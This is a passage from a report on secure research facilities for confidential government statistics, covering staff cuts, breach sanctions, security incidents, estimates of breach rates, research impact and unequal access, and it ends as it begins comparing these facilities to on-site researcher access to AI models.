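The government's major-projects authority also cited the small number of case studies and uncertainty about how the service would fit with the planned National Data Library, according to a report in The Register quoted in Briefly's *UK.gov to ditch data sharing project*. The programme originally had funding until 2029 but was due to close in March 2026.

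Diamond also estimated in the letter that the service, once fully operational, would cost about £4,645 per user per year from 2026 to 2029. That estimate must have assumed far more users. In July 2025 the directorate had about 120 full-time-equivalent staff, not counting those working on the SRS. If each cost £60,000 a year in pay and overheads, the total would be £7.2 million a year, or about £35,000 for each of the 205 analysts.

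Emma Rourke of ONS told a parliamentary committee in August 2025 that, in closing the service to outsiders, ONS had declined seven applications that could have supported the government's work on employment, health, crime and the economy. ONS wanted to concentrate on its core statistics. It was working with ADR UK to prepare data that academics might use in the SRS instead, and was developing a process for exceptional access in which users would cover the cost.

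### Fewer staff at the American agencies

American centres depend on federal staff even when a university covers the costs. The university can reimburse an administrator's salary, but only the Census Bureau can hire the administrator, and only the agencies can approve projects and release results.

Pierson, Bowen and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Midyear Update*, found that all 13 principal statistical agencies had lost staff since January 2025. These four supply data to the FSRDCs:

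| Agency | Staff in fiscal year 2024 | Staff in fiscal year 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19.3% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20.5% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | 473 | 374 | −20.9% |
| NCHS | 451 | 368 | −18.4% |

The Census Bureau's figure includes many part-time field staff. In full-time equivalents, the bureau lost 13.3% of its staff. Neither number shows how many people left the FSRDC programme, so the effect on the centres has to be partly inferred.

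Administrators are likely to be a weak point because most don't stay long. The Bureau's 2017 guidelines describe the typical administrator as a temporary employee who can serve at most two two-year terms. If all 37 centres had their own administrator under this limit, the Bureau would need to recruit at least nine a year to keep the posts filled. A long hiring pause could therefore leave some centres without an administrator, even if their hosts had the money.

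The Bureau has started hiring again, and its staff grew by 82 between June and July 2026. But Pierson and colleagues warn that recruitment has barely begun to offset the losses and does not quickly replace experience. Experience matters particularly when checking outputs with unusual results. The post of associate director for research and methodology, whose directorate ran the FSRDCs under the 2017 guidelines, was also vacant in July.

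The Census Bureau's total budget rose by 8% in 2026, mainly to prepare for the 2030 census. But its budget for current surveys fell by 3%, or 5% after inflation, and the president has requested a further cut of 9.4% for 2027. Congress rejected most of the cuts he requested for 2026, so it may reject this one too.

NCHS is at greater financial risk because its user fees often do not cover the full cost of FSRDC services. Additional projects can therefore draw on its budget, which has lost almost a fifth of its purchasing power since 2009. The president has requested another 6.5% cut for 2027. NCHS could raise its fees, which would protect its staff's time but exclude more researchers without grants.

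The clearest damage so far has been at agencies that stopped taking applications or withdrew datasets in 2025. A shortage of administrators or output checkers would be harder to see, because the published review times cover only the period before a project starts.

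## The security record

A researcher who emails a colleague an uncleared regression table commits a procedural breach of the secure research environment's rules, though the table may reveal nothing about any person or firm. Telling a rival manufacturer how much the only cement works in a district sells is a disclosure of confidential information. Vetting and training can't prevent an outside attack, because the attacker never applied for access or took an oath.

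A facility can have a hundred procedural breaches and no disclosures, so a single total of "breaches" is hard to interpret. The Census Bureau also defines disclosure broadly, to include a sufficiently close estimate of someone's income and usually the fact that a particular firm is in a survey. A researcher who mentions at lunch that a company was in the sample may therefore have made a disclosure. Looking up a neighbour's record without permission is also a data breach, even if the information never leaves the facility.

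British facilities must decide how much risk of identification is acceptable. In June 2025, after delays to several SRS projects, ONS explained its approach to the Research Accreditation Panel, which accredits projects and facilities. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 June 2025* (2025) record that members discussed what the law means by "reasonably likely" and whether a project's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. They agreed to invite data owners and facilities to a session on the subject.

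### How the American centres respond

FSRDC researchers must report a breach as soon as they suspect one. A December 2020 memorandum, reprinted in the Census Bureau's handbook, gives them one hour to tell the Bureau's computer incident team if the breach may involve personal information, such as names, medical histories or Social Security numbers. For other confidential data, such as a company's sales, they have one business day to tell a manager. The handbook's main text is stricter and requires researchers to report any breach immediately.

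Investigators then establish whether a breach occurred, which data it involved, whether it was deliberate, and whether the researcher reported it or somebody else found it. They keep the researcher's name confidential until they verify the breach. When the case does not involve personal information, they also ask whether staff would have approved the release if the researcher had requested it. If the researcher denies an unapproved disclosure in such a case, the deciding official must consult the director of at least one uninvolved centre.

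The sanctions depend mainly on whether the release would have passed the output check:

| Breach | Sanction | Whom the Bureau normally informs |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless release without approval, first offence | Suspension from the centres for a period set by the FSRDC director | The researcher's supervisor, such as a dean |
| Harmless release, second offence | One-year ban on applying for new projects, starting when the current project expires | The head of the researcher's institution |
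| Harmless release, third offence | Immediate suspension of Special Sworn Status and a lifetime ban | The head of the institution |
| Disclosure of confidential information | Immediate suspension of Special Sworn Status, and possibly a lifetime ban and referral for prosecution | The head of the institution, and the IRS if tax data are involved |

The Bureau can be more lenient about the letters if a harmless release of census or tax data was accidental, especially if the researcher reported it. It may choose not to tell the supervisor about a first offence, and may write to the supervisor instead of the university president about a second. This gives researchers a reason to report their mistakes, although a first offence still leads to a suspension.

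A breach can also affect colleagues who did nothing wrong. The centre reviews its procedures after any confirmed breach, and the Bureau may close it temporarily or permanently after two or more within twelve months. This threshold is the same for centres of all sizes. Suppose each researcher has a one-in-1,000 chance of a confirmed breach each year. A centre with 150 researchers, about as many as Boston's, would have a 1% chance of two or more breaches in a year, compared with about 0.01% for a centre with 15. The larger centre would be roughly 90 times as likely to face possible closure, even though its researchers were just as careful.

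The threat of closure gives researchers a reason to correct each other's bad habits, but also to keep quiet about a colleague's mistake, because everyone could lose access after a second report in the same year.

### Reporting and sanctions elsewhere

European facilities also use penalties that affect more than the individual. Under its *Sanction rules*, Statistics Denmark may suspend a user's entire institution, which goes further than the Dutch practice of penalising the whole project. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics tells applicants that it may pass their details to other accredited facilities if it suspects a breach, so a researcher who breaks the rules at one facility could lose access to several.

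Such penalties may deter researchers more than the threat of prison does. *Restricted data management*, a review of how organisations protect research data, cites research in which many data users worried more about losing access, funding and their colleagues' respect than about legal penalties. If so, the letter to the dean in the American scheme is a stronger deterrent than it looks.

Until late 2025, British facilities had no formal common procedure for reporting incidents to the body that accredits them. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 22 September 2025* (2025) record the panel's support for one, with standard forms, from 1 December. The official who proposed it preferred that facilities report major incidents as soon as practical, without a fixed deadline. Panel members wanted clearer definitions of minor and significant changes so that facilities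 would not over-report. They also suggested extending the procedure to researchers, which the secretariat agreed to consider.

The flexible deadline is easier on staff than the American one-hour limit, but it makes late reporting hard to identify. Also, if facilities define a minor incident differently, their counts will not be comparable.

European data protection law creates separate duties to notify the regulator and to notify the people affected. Statistics Denmark's *DPO rapport 2021* (2022), an internal review by its data protection officers, covers the two duties in separate chapters. An output with an unrounded number may require neither notice if it poses no risk to anyone, so a regulator's count would omit many of the breaches that a facility records.

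### Breaches by researchers

The largest published count of rule breaches comes from New Zealand. Its statistical agency, Stats NZ, runs the Integrated Data Infrastructure (IDI), which contains census and administrative records on nearly everyone in the country. The news site Stuff reported that researchers and others had breached the IDI's rules more than 100 times since 2015, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Most breaches were rounding errors by researchers. Stats NZ officials said none had violated a citizen's privacy.

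Failing to round counts can matter even when it causes no harm, because exact counts make it easier to learn about a small group by subtracting one table from another.

Stats NZ had given more than 1,400 researchers access since 2018. With 100 breaches, that is about seven per 100 researchers, but this rate is rough because the count of breaches starts three years earlier. The number of outputs researchers submitted would be a better denominator, since someone who releases 50 tables has many more chances to forget to round than someone who releases one.

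The assurance about privacy comes from the agency that runs the database and can cover only the breaches the agency knows about. Outsiders had sought more detail for years. In March 2018, Beagle used New Zealand's freedom of information law to request details of every breach of the access rules, including its date and the policy involved (*Breaches of IDI policy*, 2018).

Comparable figures for Britain and the United States are harder to find. The British panel continued the SRS's accreditation in September 2025 and reviewed the accreditation service's performance for the year in December. But neither the September minutes nor the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 8 December 2025* (2025) gives a number of breaches to compare with the SRS's 868 projects and the roughly 1,900 active researchers that ADR UK reports. The US Census Bureau's handbook contains a scale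 of sanctions for repeat offenders but no figures on how often staff have used it. The more than 600 projects the bureau has listed would be a natural denominator for such a count.

### What happened when researchers could download the data

Secure research environments are meant to prevent the kind of data exposure that recently occurred at UK Biobank, which is a charity rather than a statistical agency and holds health data on 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank allowed approved researchers to download datasets. According to the PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*, a small number of them accidentally included parts of the data when they published their code online.

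A more serious case became public in April 2026. Sellers had listed UK Biobank data on a Chinese consumer website. At least one dataset covered all 500,000 volunteers, according to Civil Society's *Research charity refers itself to ICO*. A British minister told Parliament that the datasets contained no identifiable data. The British and Chinese governments and the vendor had the listings removed, and no sales took place. UK Biobank suspended the institutions and individuals involved.

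medConfidential (2026), a campaign group, disputes the reassuring parts of this account. It argues that somebody could recognise well-known volunteers from unusual health events described on their Wikipedia pages. It also reports that it knows of hundreds of leaks, that UK Biobank privately admits to more than 500, and that there is an unknown number beyond those. One leak became known only because students on a 2024 university course had posted their work on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.

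The group has long criticized UK Biobank, so its totals need independent confirmation. But the students' case shows that detection can depend heavily on chance, since probably nobody would have noticed if they had kept the files on a laptop.

A researcher using a thin client could not have made the same mistake, because the data would never have been on their own computer. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called UK Biobank's move to a platform that blocks downloads its most important change, because the earlier arrangement had relied on trust. medConfidential alleges that the platform still had a working download function after UK Biobank said it had ended downloads in 2024. If that is right, the platform then offered much less protection than its name suggested, and an agency should test whether users can get data out of a system before calling it secure.

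### Attacks from outside

In 2015 hackers broke into a US Census Bureau database through a badly chosen configuration setting and posted four files on their own site. The Bureau's *Update on the Census Bureau's IT Security Incident* (2015) said that confidential answers from households and businesses were not in the database but on a separate internal network. The Bureau gave this assurance after three days of looking for further damage, while it was still investigating. The incident supports the practice of keeping confidential data apart from public websites, but it did not test the defences of the internal network.

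In January 2020, hackers used a publicly known flaw to enter the Census Bureau's remote-access servers and create user accounts. They stole no data, according to the Commerce Department's inspector general (FCW, *Census servers hacked in 2020*, 2021). But they were in the system for more than two weeks before anyone noticed, partly because nobody had configured an automated security tool to send its alerts to incident responders.

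The inspector general later published the results of a test in which hired specialists posed as hackers. They gained control of an administrator account without being noticed and reached employees' hiring forms, which included Social Security numbers and home addresses. They then simulated moving this information out of the Bureau. The Record's *Census Bureau disputes inspector general claim that hacking team gained unauthorized access* reports that the Bureau disputed the finding. The files it describes contained employees' information, so the test is not evidence that the specialists could have read census answers.

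The real attack and the test both exposed weak detection. A research centre's activity logs are likewise useful only if somebody reads them or receives a working alert.

### How much a clean record proves

Agencies can't calculate the risk of a breach from their controls alone. Bailie and Gong note that the Five Safes are hard to quantify, so in practice an agency ranks its options from weaker to stronger. It therefore has to learn about the risk from experience. The upper limits given earlier for leaks from home working come from a simple formula that applies to any facility with no known breaches.

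Suppose each of *n* projects has the same chance *r* of a breach, independently of the others, and the agency would detect every breach. The chance of a clean record is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *r* ≈ 3/*n*.

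The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 100 projects the upper limit is about 3%.

If the agency detects only a share *d* of breaches, each project has a chance of *r* × *d* of producing a detected breach. The upper limit on *r* then rises to 3/(*nd*). The next table applies this to 868 projects, the number the Office for National Statistics counted in the SRS in July 2026, and assumes for illustration that none has had a detected breach.

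| Share of breaches detected | Upper limit on the breach rate | Equivalent number of projects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.35% | 3 |
| Half | 0.7% | 6 |
| One in five | 1.7% | 15 |
| One in twenty | 6.9% | 60 |

The number of projects in the last column is 3/*d*, whatever the size of the facility. A clean record at a large facility is therefore evidence of a lower breach rate than a clean record at a small one, but not of fewer hidden breaches.

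The calculation also treats every project as equally exposed, although 254 of the 868 had started within the previous year and some researchers had probably barely logged in. An agency would get a more meaningful rate by counting years of active use.

Exposure matters just as much when comparing kinds of access. *In defence of Scientific Use Files* (Magder, Ritchie and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for a long-running British study whose data are available both as a licensed download and in a secure facility. Between 2020 and 2025, 17,295 people used the standard download and 216 used the secure version. If both groups were equally careful, the download would produce about 80 times as many breaches because more people used it.

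By the same formula, if about 100 procedural breaches in New Zealand led to no loss of privacy, the share of such breaches that do harm is unlikely to exceed 3%. If Stats NZ would have recognised only half of the harmful ones, the limit rises to 6%. This is fairly good evidence that rounding errors are usually harmless, but it doesn't show how often researchers deliberately copy records.

An agency could estimate *d* by testing itself. It might add 50 output requests with known errors to the queue and see how many the reviewers catch. If they caught 45, it could reasonably assume that they detect most errors of that kind. To find out whether anyone would notice a researcher photographing the screen, it would have to send in a tester to do it. The inspector general's exercise was this kind of test for outside attacks.

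### Mistakes, shortcuts and theft

Many specialists believe researchers rarely mean harm. Ritchie, Green and colleagues say the two most common risks are mistakes and attempts to avoid inconvenient rules. *Using pedagogical and psychological insights to train analysts using confidential data* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) calls the risk of malicious misuse by genuine researchers "vanishingly small".

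They criticise the traditional "policing" style of training, which treats researchers as potential intruders and warns them about fines and prison. They argue that academics are motivated mainly by interest in their work and its value, and that people who attend a course only to stay out of prison are unlikely to pay much attention. *Effective Researcher Management* (2010) had already argued that agencies should train researchers to understand the risks and cooperate with staff, instead of treating researchers as a risk and trying to make the data completely safe.

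In 2017, ONS commissioned Green and Ritchie to design a new course. It uses discussion and exercises to build trust between researchers and staff, and aims mainly to change behaviour rather than deliver information. The course is now central to British practice, and organisations in other countries have adopted parts of it. Green and Ritchie consider it highly successful, but its popularity does not show that it reduces breaches. Comparing breach rates before and after 2017, or between people who took different courses, would provide much better evidence.

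The known incidents mostly fit Green and Ritchie's view. New Zealand's researchers forgot to round their figures, and some of UK Biobank's researchers published data along with their code. In *The UK Biobank breach shows the need for data management training*, Green and Ritchie argue that a few "bad apples" can't explain the problem, because modern research culture encourages people to share widely. A researcher whose journal asks for all the code behind a paper can easily upload a folder without checking what else is in it.

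Avoiding an inconvenient rule differs from making a mistake because the researcher knows about the rule. An economist with a conference on Friday and a six-week wait for an output check might copy one coefficient from the screen, confident that it reveals nothing, and she would probably be right. Better training might make her hesitate, but a faster check would remove the temptation. The Census Bureau partly does this by releasing signs and significance levels more quickly.

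The main weakness in the case for trust is that agencies are much better at detecting honest mistakes than deliberate misuse. Reviewers see a rounding error because it is in the output a researcher submits, but someone stealing data would submit nothing. Suppose researchers make 100 mistakes and commit 20 deliberate breaches, and staff detect 90% of the mistakes but only 5% of the breaches. The record will show 90 mistakes and one deliberate breach, so mistakes will appear to make up 99% of incidents when they actually make up 83%.

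Magder and colleagues, who include Ritchie, support trusting researchers but accept that a trained and vetted researcher could write down results from the screen and publish them without staff noticing. They add that a facility would be unlikely to spot somebody using data for a slightly different purpose from the approved one. They believe that researchers are "well-intentioned but may sometimes be careless and self-centred", but describe their evidence as largely anecdotal.

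Poor detection does not show that theft is widespread. A researcher who has spent months getting access would risk their career by stealing data, and most people would struggle to profit from an anonymous household's survey answers. The incentive is stronger for business records, since a competitor or an investor might pay for a large company's unpublished sales figures. It would make sense for agencies to concentrate checks on commercially valuable data and rely more on training for the rest.

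Training and enforcement can also work together. The American rules treat an accidental, self-reported release more leniently than a concealed one. An agency that punished every mistake harshly would probably hear about fewer of them, so its record would look better even though it knew less about its mistakes.

### Who controls the agency?

Thin clients, badge readers and output checks restrict visiting researchers much more than they restrict the agency's own administrators, who run the servers, or the senior officials who decide how the government uses the data.

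The main protection against those officials is the law. As the Congressional Research Service explains, section 9 of Title 13 applies to the Commerce Secretary and the department's employees as well as to outside researchers. If a secretary told staff to find one family's census answers for use in a tax investigation, the order would be illegal, but somebody inside the Bureau would have to refuse or report it. Outside researchers would be unlikely to find out, because they can open only the datasets approved for their projects. Congress could also change the law after people had answered the census.

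Breach procedures often deal mainly with visiting researchers. The FSRDC memorandum covers suspected breaches by researchers, and the Census Bureau leads the investigation. The Administrative Data Research Network (2015), a British network of research centres and data-linking services, left its own workers out of its published breach policy. Their employers' local procedures applied instead, with detailed vetting and, in the most severe cases, possible dismissal or prosecution. These procedures may have been just as strict, but they varied between organisations, so the public could not easily tell.

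Outside scrutiny helps, although it is not always fully independent. The British panel includes independent members and members from several government departments, which makes it harder for ONS to overlook a problem at its own facility. But ONS also supplies the panel's security adviser, and one of the two people who presented the SRS's assessment in September 2025 appears in the June minutes as an ONS employee. The American inspector general has shown more independence by publishing findings that the Census Bureau disputed. Those findings concerned computer security, however, and an audit of passwords and alerts might not reveal misuse of the data by someone with a valid account.

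Officials can also change the permitted use openly. medConfidential complains that UK Biobank persuaded a former health secretary to let it and others reuse a dataset that was meant only for pandemic research. Locked rooms and output checks do not protect against such a decision, because researchers who use the data for a purpose a minister has approved are following the rules.

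## What research the facilities have produced and whom they exclude

Between 1991 and 2019, about 15% of papers that used the US Census Bureau's confidential records appeared in one of the five most prestigious economics journals, compared with 8% of other papers by US-based economists (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026, *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research*). But successful economists at rich universities get access more easily, and their papers might have done well with any data.

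Comparing papers by the same author removes part of this problem. An author's papers based on the confidential records were still 50% more likely than their other papers to appear in a top-five journal, and they received 28% more citations than the author's other papers in the same journal. But a researcher who faces months of paperwork probably saves the centre for their best ideas, so this comparison may still exaggerate what the data contribute.

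### Comparing economists before and after a centre opened

In a fairer test, some economists would get access for reasons unrelated to their talent. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) came close to this in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?* by studying the growth of the FSRDC network. Between 1994 and 2019, 31 centres opened in different places and years, which let economists at the host institutions use the data without travelling.

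The study compares the change in output among economists at universities with a centre with the change over the same years among economists at similarly ranked universities without one. Suppose 100 economists at a host university published 12 papers a year in top journals before the centre opened and 17 afterwards, while 100 economists at a similar university went from 11 to 14. Output rose by five papers at the host and by three at the other university, so the estimated effect of the centre is two papers a year per 100 economists. The host's slightly higher starting point doesn't affect the estimate, because the calculation uses only the changes.

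To do this for thousands of economists at once, the study fits the equation

*y*ᵢⱼₜ = α + β × Accessⱼₜ + μᵢ + (δₜ × ωⱼ) + εᵢⱼₜ

Here *y* is the output of economist *i* at university *j* in year *t*. Access is 0 until the economist has worked at an institution with an open centre and 1 from then on. The term μ is the economist's usual output, δ × ω accounts for whatever affected universities of similar rank that year, and ε is the remaining variation. The effect of access is β.

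The method works only if, without the centres, economists at host universities would have followed the same trend as economists elsewhere. If universities won centres because their economics departments were already improving, the estimate would be too high. Nagaraj and Tranchero interviewed nine administrators and users, who said that where centres opened depended heavily on chance and geography. The National Science Foundation, which helped pay for new centres, wanted to spread them around the country. Stanford had to wait until 2010 because Berkeley, about 40 miles away, already had one. Publication records support this account, since output at future hosts was not rising faster than elsewhere before their centres opened.

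The sample covers 1990 to 2019 and includes 10,060 US-based economists who do mainly empirical work. About 79% never worked at an institution with a centre. Of the rest, 928 gained access when a centre opened where they worked, 615 gained it by moving to an institution that had one, and 532 had access throughout.

| Yearly output of 100 economists | Sample average | Estimated effect of a local centre | Change |
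|---|---|---|---|
| Papers using FSRDC data | 0.5 | +0.6 | +116% |
| Other papers citing that research | 4.1 | +1.1 | +26% |
| Papers in top journals | 12.6 | +2.3 | +18% |
| Papers weighted by citations over five years | 491 | +124 | +25% |
| Papers cited in policy documents | 25.2 | +3.6 | +14% |

Data use levelled off three to five years after a centre opened. The number of papers in top journals, counting leading specialist journals as well as the top five, barely changed in the first few years. Both delays make sense given how long approval, analysis and publication take.

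Local access greatly increased data use, even though economists could always travel or find a co-author elsewhere. But fewer than 4% of the economists in the sample ever published a paper based on the data.

### How secure the results are

Even if the additional 0.6 papers that use the data all appeared in top journals, they would explain only about a quarter of the increase of 2.3 papers in those journals. When Nagaraj and Tranchero excluded everyone who had used the data, the estimated effect fell by only 21%, to 1.8 papers.

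They attribute this to economists learning from colleagues. Economists with a local centre cited more research based on the confidential data and made more use of other administrative records and methods based on natural experiments. Among non-users, only those who cited FSRDC research, or who had relatively many colleagues using the data, became more productive. The citation result is partly circular, though, because economists who publish more papers have more chances to cite FSRDC research.

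Two comparisons count against the possibility that the hosts improved for another reason, such as a new budget for applied economics. Economists at other institutions within ten miles of a centre, who would not have shared the host's budget, also published more in top journals, by about 1.4 papers per 100 economists a year. Within host universities, empirical economists gained relative to theorists, who had little use for the data. Nagaraj and Tranchero also report that centres had no effect on theorists, but this estimate is too imprecise to add much, because its margin of error includes a gain of 2.3 papers, the same as the effect on empirical economists.

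The result for top journals is less certain than the results for data use and citations. When centres open in different years, the standard calculation can use early hosts as a comparison group for later ones, which distorts the estimate if the effect grows over time. A method that avoids this problem gave a similar increase of about 2.0 papers, but the 95% confidence interval was −1.2 to 5.1, so the true effect could be zero. The effects on data use, citations and policy mentions remained statistically significant.

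The study also doesn't show how much economics as a whole gained. Top journals publish a limited number of papers, so an extra one from a host university may displace one from elsewhere. The study covers only economics, although researchers in health and demography use the centres too, and it doesn't count improvements to the Census Bureau's own data.

Nagaraj and Tranchero estimate that a centre is worth its cost when four or five institutions share it. They value an extra publication in a top journal at about $27,000, based on professors' salaries. Their calculation omits the space the host provides and relies on the least certain of the main estimates.

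### Two findings that needed the records

In a 2009 paper, the economists Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow estimated that manufacturing productivity would rise by up to 50% in China and 60% in India if those countries allocated capital and labour across factories as the United States does. They used the United States as a realistic benchmark because some factories are much more productive than others even in a rich country. Industry totals don't show these differences, so Hsieh and Klenow used confidential records of individual US plants at the Berkeley centre.

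By the end of 2019, more than 640 policy documents had cited the paper. Hsieh told Nagaraj and Tranchero that the paper would have been impossible without the FSRDC data. He had learned about the data from a graduate student, years after the Berkeley centre opened. Klenow, who was at Stanford, said he would probably not have started the project without a co-author at Berkeley.

In a 2010 paper, Michael Greenstone, Richard Hornbeck and Enrico Moretti studied how a large new plant affects existing plants nearby by comparing counties that had won such a plant with counties that had narrowly missed out. Five years after the opening, existing plants in the winning counties were 12% more productive than those in the losing counties. The researchers had to follow the same plants over time and know where each one was. County totals would have included the new plant, so they could have risen even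 if no existing plant had improved.

Policy documents had cited this paper 101 times by 2019. Some cited it as evidence that programmes to attract manufacturers work, which goes beyond its finding about neighbouring plants. Policy citation counts are therefore a better measure of how much attention research receives than of whether it leads to good policy.

### Whom distance, money and residence rules exclude

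Economists' use of FSRDC data falls by more than half over the first 50 miles from a centre. Several administrators told Nagaraj and Tranchero that an hour's commute is enough to discourage researchers from applying.

Funding helps researchers who are far from a centre. A professor with a grant can hire an assistant, help the assistant obtain clearance and send them to the centre. Among researchers more than five miles from a host, economists with external funding account for most of the use. Remote access should reduce this advantage for eligible projects.

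Of the 342 institutions in the sample that Nagaraj and colleagues studied, only 122 had an author on a paper that used the Census Bureau's confidential data. The papers also tended to have more established authors:

| Share of papers with at least one author who | Papers using the confidential data | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| had already published in a top-five journal | 59% | 38% |
| worked in a top-ten economics department | 42% | 35% |

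The first gap is three times as large as the second, so a researcher's own record may matter more than their employer's prestige. A newcomer at a famous university still has to learn the application process and wait for approval. A less famous university may also be outside the local consortium, and its researchers then usually have to pay the room fee.

The wait is especially risky for people on short contracts. One of Nagaraj and Tranchero's interviewees thought it would be "dangerous" for a new assistant professor to rely on FSRDC research to get tenure. Someone who had started as a doctoral student would be much better placed, because they would already have work under way.

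Foreign doctoral students can rarely start early in their degrees because of the three-year residence rule. A student who moves to the United States for a five-year degree becomes eligible after the third year. If clearance takes four months and the final output check takes six weeks, about a year and a half remains for the research.

Journalists face a different obstacle because the Census Bureau requires projects to describe groups, while an investigative reporter often wants to know what one company did. A newspaper could propose a statistical study of, say, wages in meatpacking, but it would have to show a benefit to the Bureau and could not name the firms. Germany's research data centres give only research institutions access to their confidential files.

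Informal contacts also help people get access. Sarathy and boyd, in *The Gift of Federal Statistics*, interviewed 15 people, including Census Bureau staff, centre directors, researchers and funders. They call the process "unpredictable, bureaucratic, and inequitable". They also explain that agencies use trusted networks and keep a low profile because they are underfunded and exposed to political attack, and a researcher who misused the data could damage them badly. Relying on people they know is a reasonable way to limit that risk, but it favours applicants whose advisers and colleagues have already used a centre.

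Staff cuts have probably made access harder for everyone else. For *What Do Public Data Users Actually Need Right Now?*, Steiger and Jackson surveyed more than 500 users of federal statistics in early 2026. Some reported that approvals for restricted data were taking months instead of days, and that they no longer had anyone to call when something went wrong. The survey covered federal data in general, so it doesn't show how many FSRDC users had these problems.

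The survey of potential users that Castro presented came from the first phase of a federal pilot, which was also meant to make funding available to underserved communities and institutions. Grants could pay for room fees, travel and assistants, but would not help a student who had not lived in the country long enough to qualify for access.

Some economists avoid the problem by studying another country. One interviewee told Nagaraj and Tranchero that German and Dutch data are much easier to work with, and that a researcher who only wants to test a theory may not need American data. The results are less useful to an American official who wants to know whether they hold in the United States.

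### Why replication is difficult

Researchers who use public data can post it with their code, and a sceptical reader may be able to rerun the analysis in an afternoon. To rerun an FSRDC study, the reader needs months to get approval and clearance, and the project must offer the Census Bureau a benefit. A replicator who expects to find errors in a dataset could probably meet that requirement, but checking that a published figure is correct would be harder to justify.

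Even a paper's original authors can't always return to the data. The Census Bureau lets a team reopen a finished project up to twice, for at most a year each time, to respond to a journal's referees. The team must explain how the extra work adds to the project's promised benefits, and projects with tax data also need IRS approval. Any other follow-up, which may include answering a critic after publication, requires a new proposal.

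The Bureau requires researchers to document every step from the original files to the published results, in enough detail for somebody else to reproduce them. A project's files stay on the server for two years after the project ends and then go to backup tape, from which staff can restore them. TRACE describes a policy of keeping archived files for seven years, which may be too short for a paper that becomes influential slowly. It also points out that the datasets have no permanent public identifier, so a reader can't easily confirm which version the authors used.

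The required technical report helps future researchers inside the centres more than it helps the public. It often contains confidential figures, so the Bureau publishes only the abstract. A member of staff checks that the report is clear and that it lists the relevant folders, which is much less work than rerunning the analysis. The report needs to cover only the benefits promised to the Bureau, which may differ from the main result of the journal article.

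Researchers don't always follow the documentation rules. Nagaraj and Tranchero found that many published papers lacked the required disclaimer, and that the Bureau struggled to enforce its requirement that researchers submit a working paper. The Bureau now withholds a project's final results until the team has submitted its closing report, which should improve compliance.

Publishing the code lets outsiders find some mistakes without seeing the data. For example, a reader might notice that a program drops all firms with missing sales, but could not tell whether this removes 10 firms or 10,000.

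Another option is to have someone who already has access to the data run the authors' code. The Labor Dynamics Institute's *Session 4*, a discussion of replication with confidential data, asked whether journals could use a network of such people. FSRDC staff can already do part of what this would need, since they can copy programs and data between two projects approved for the same datasets and years. But the second team could publish its check only if the check fell within the scope of its own project.

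In 2019, France's CASD began offering reproducibility certification by cascad, an independent non-profit agency, according to *Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification*. Once the authorities give permission, a cascad reviewer runs the authors' code on the same confidential data and compares the output with the tables and figures in the article. The reviewer works in a separate secure environment from the one the authors used, so a leftover file or an undocumented change is more likely to be noticed.

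CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot, which shows that the method works but is a small number for a service with nearly 2,000 active user accounts. Researchers request the certificate themselves, and those who doubt their own code are unlikely to ask. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes it as a way for researchers to signal to their peers that their work is reproducible. A certificate shows only that the code and data produce the published numbers. If the researchers chose a misleading comparison group, the reviewer would reproduce the misleading result.

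The IAB reruns every researcher's final programs, which serves a similar purpose, though no independent party compares the results with the published article.

### Who chooses the questions

The Census Bureau decides what outsiders may study with data they often cannot get elsewhere, so it could favour research that suits it. Sarathy and boyd found that agencies worry about researchers using their access to undermine the legitimacy of the data collectors. That worry could count against a critic whose project is sound.

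The Bureau replies that the law requires a benefit. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the Bureau should drop the benefit test, because only Congress can do that. Britain's system, which requires research to serve the public good, shows that a different law is possible. But the law does not specify how large a benefit must be. Reviewers have to judge that, so the legal requirement does not justify every decision the Bureau makes under the test.

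The approved projects suggest that the test excludes fewer subjects than its wording implies. Hsieh and Klenow's research on Chinese and Indian factories passed after they proposed a new method for explaining differences in productivity. Criticism of the Bureau's data can also count as a benefit, because it helps staff improve the data. The test may therefore be hardest for researchers who don't know how to present a benefit to pass, which would again favour people with experienced colleagues.

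However, approved projects don't show which questions researchers never proposed. If an economist expects a refusal and studies something else, there is no record of the abandoned question. The Bureau could answer some of its critics by publishing which standard each rejected proposal failed, but this would still leave out people who never applied.

The data also influence what researchers study. Labour economics and applied microeconomics account for 58% of papers that use the confidential records, more than twice their share of other economics papers. Macroeconomics accounts for 5%, compared with 11% of other economics papers. The most likely reason is that the Bureau holds detailed records of firms and workers, which suit some fields much better than others.

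Nagaraj and Tranchero looked for a similar shift among economists who gained a local centre. Their chance of publishing on a typical FSRDC topic in a given year rose by 1.4 percentage points. The increase for other topics was almost as large, at 1.2 points, though it was not statistically significant. The economists may have published more on everything, so this is weak evidence that the centres changed their choice of subject.

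Nagaraj and colleagues raise the possibility that good administrative data draw researchers away from collecting their own. If so, the Bureau's decisions about what to ask in its surveys could influence economics more than its decisions about which proposals to approve.

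## What the facilities show about on-site access to AI models

AI companies have begun letting outside researchers work in their offices for much the same reason that statistical agencies built secure rooms. The researchers need material that the owner is unwilling to release. Until recently, most outside testers sent prompts and read the model's answers through a chat window or a similar connection. This is enough to test whether a model will write a fraudulent email when asked, but other safety tests require the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a view of its internal calculations, or records of how the company trained it.

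### What a chat window can't show

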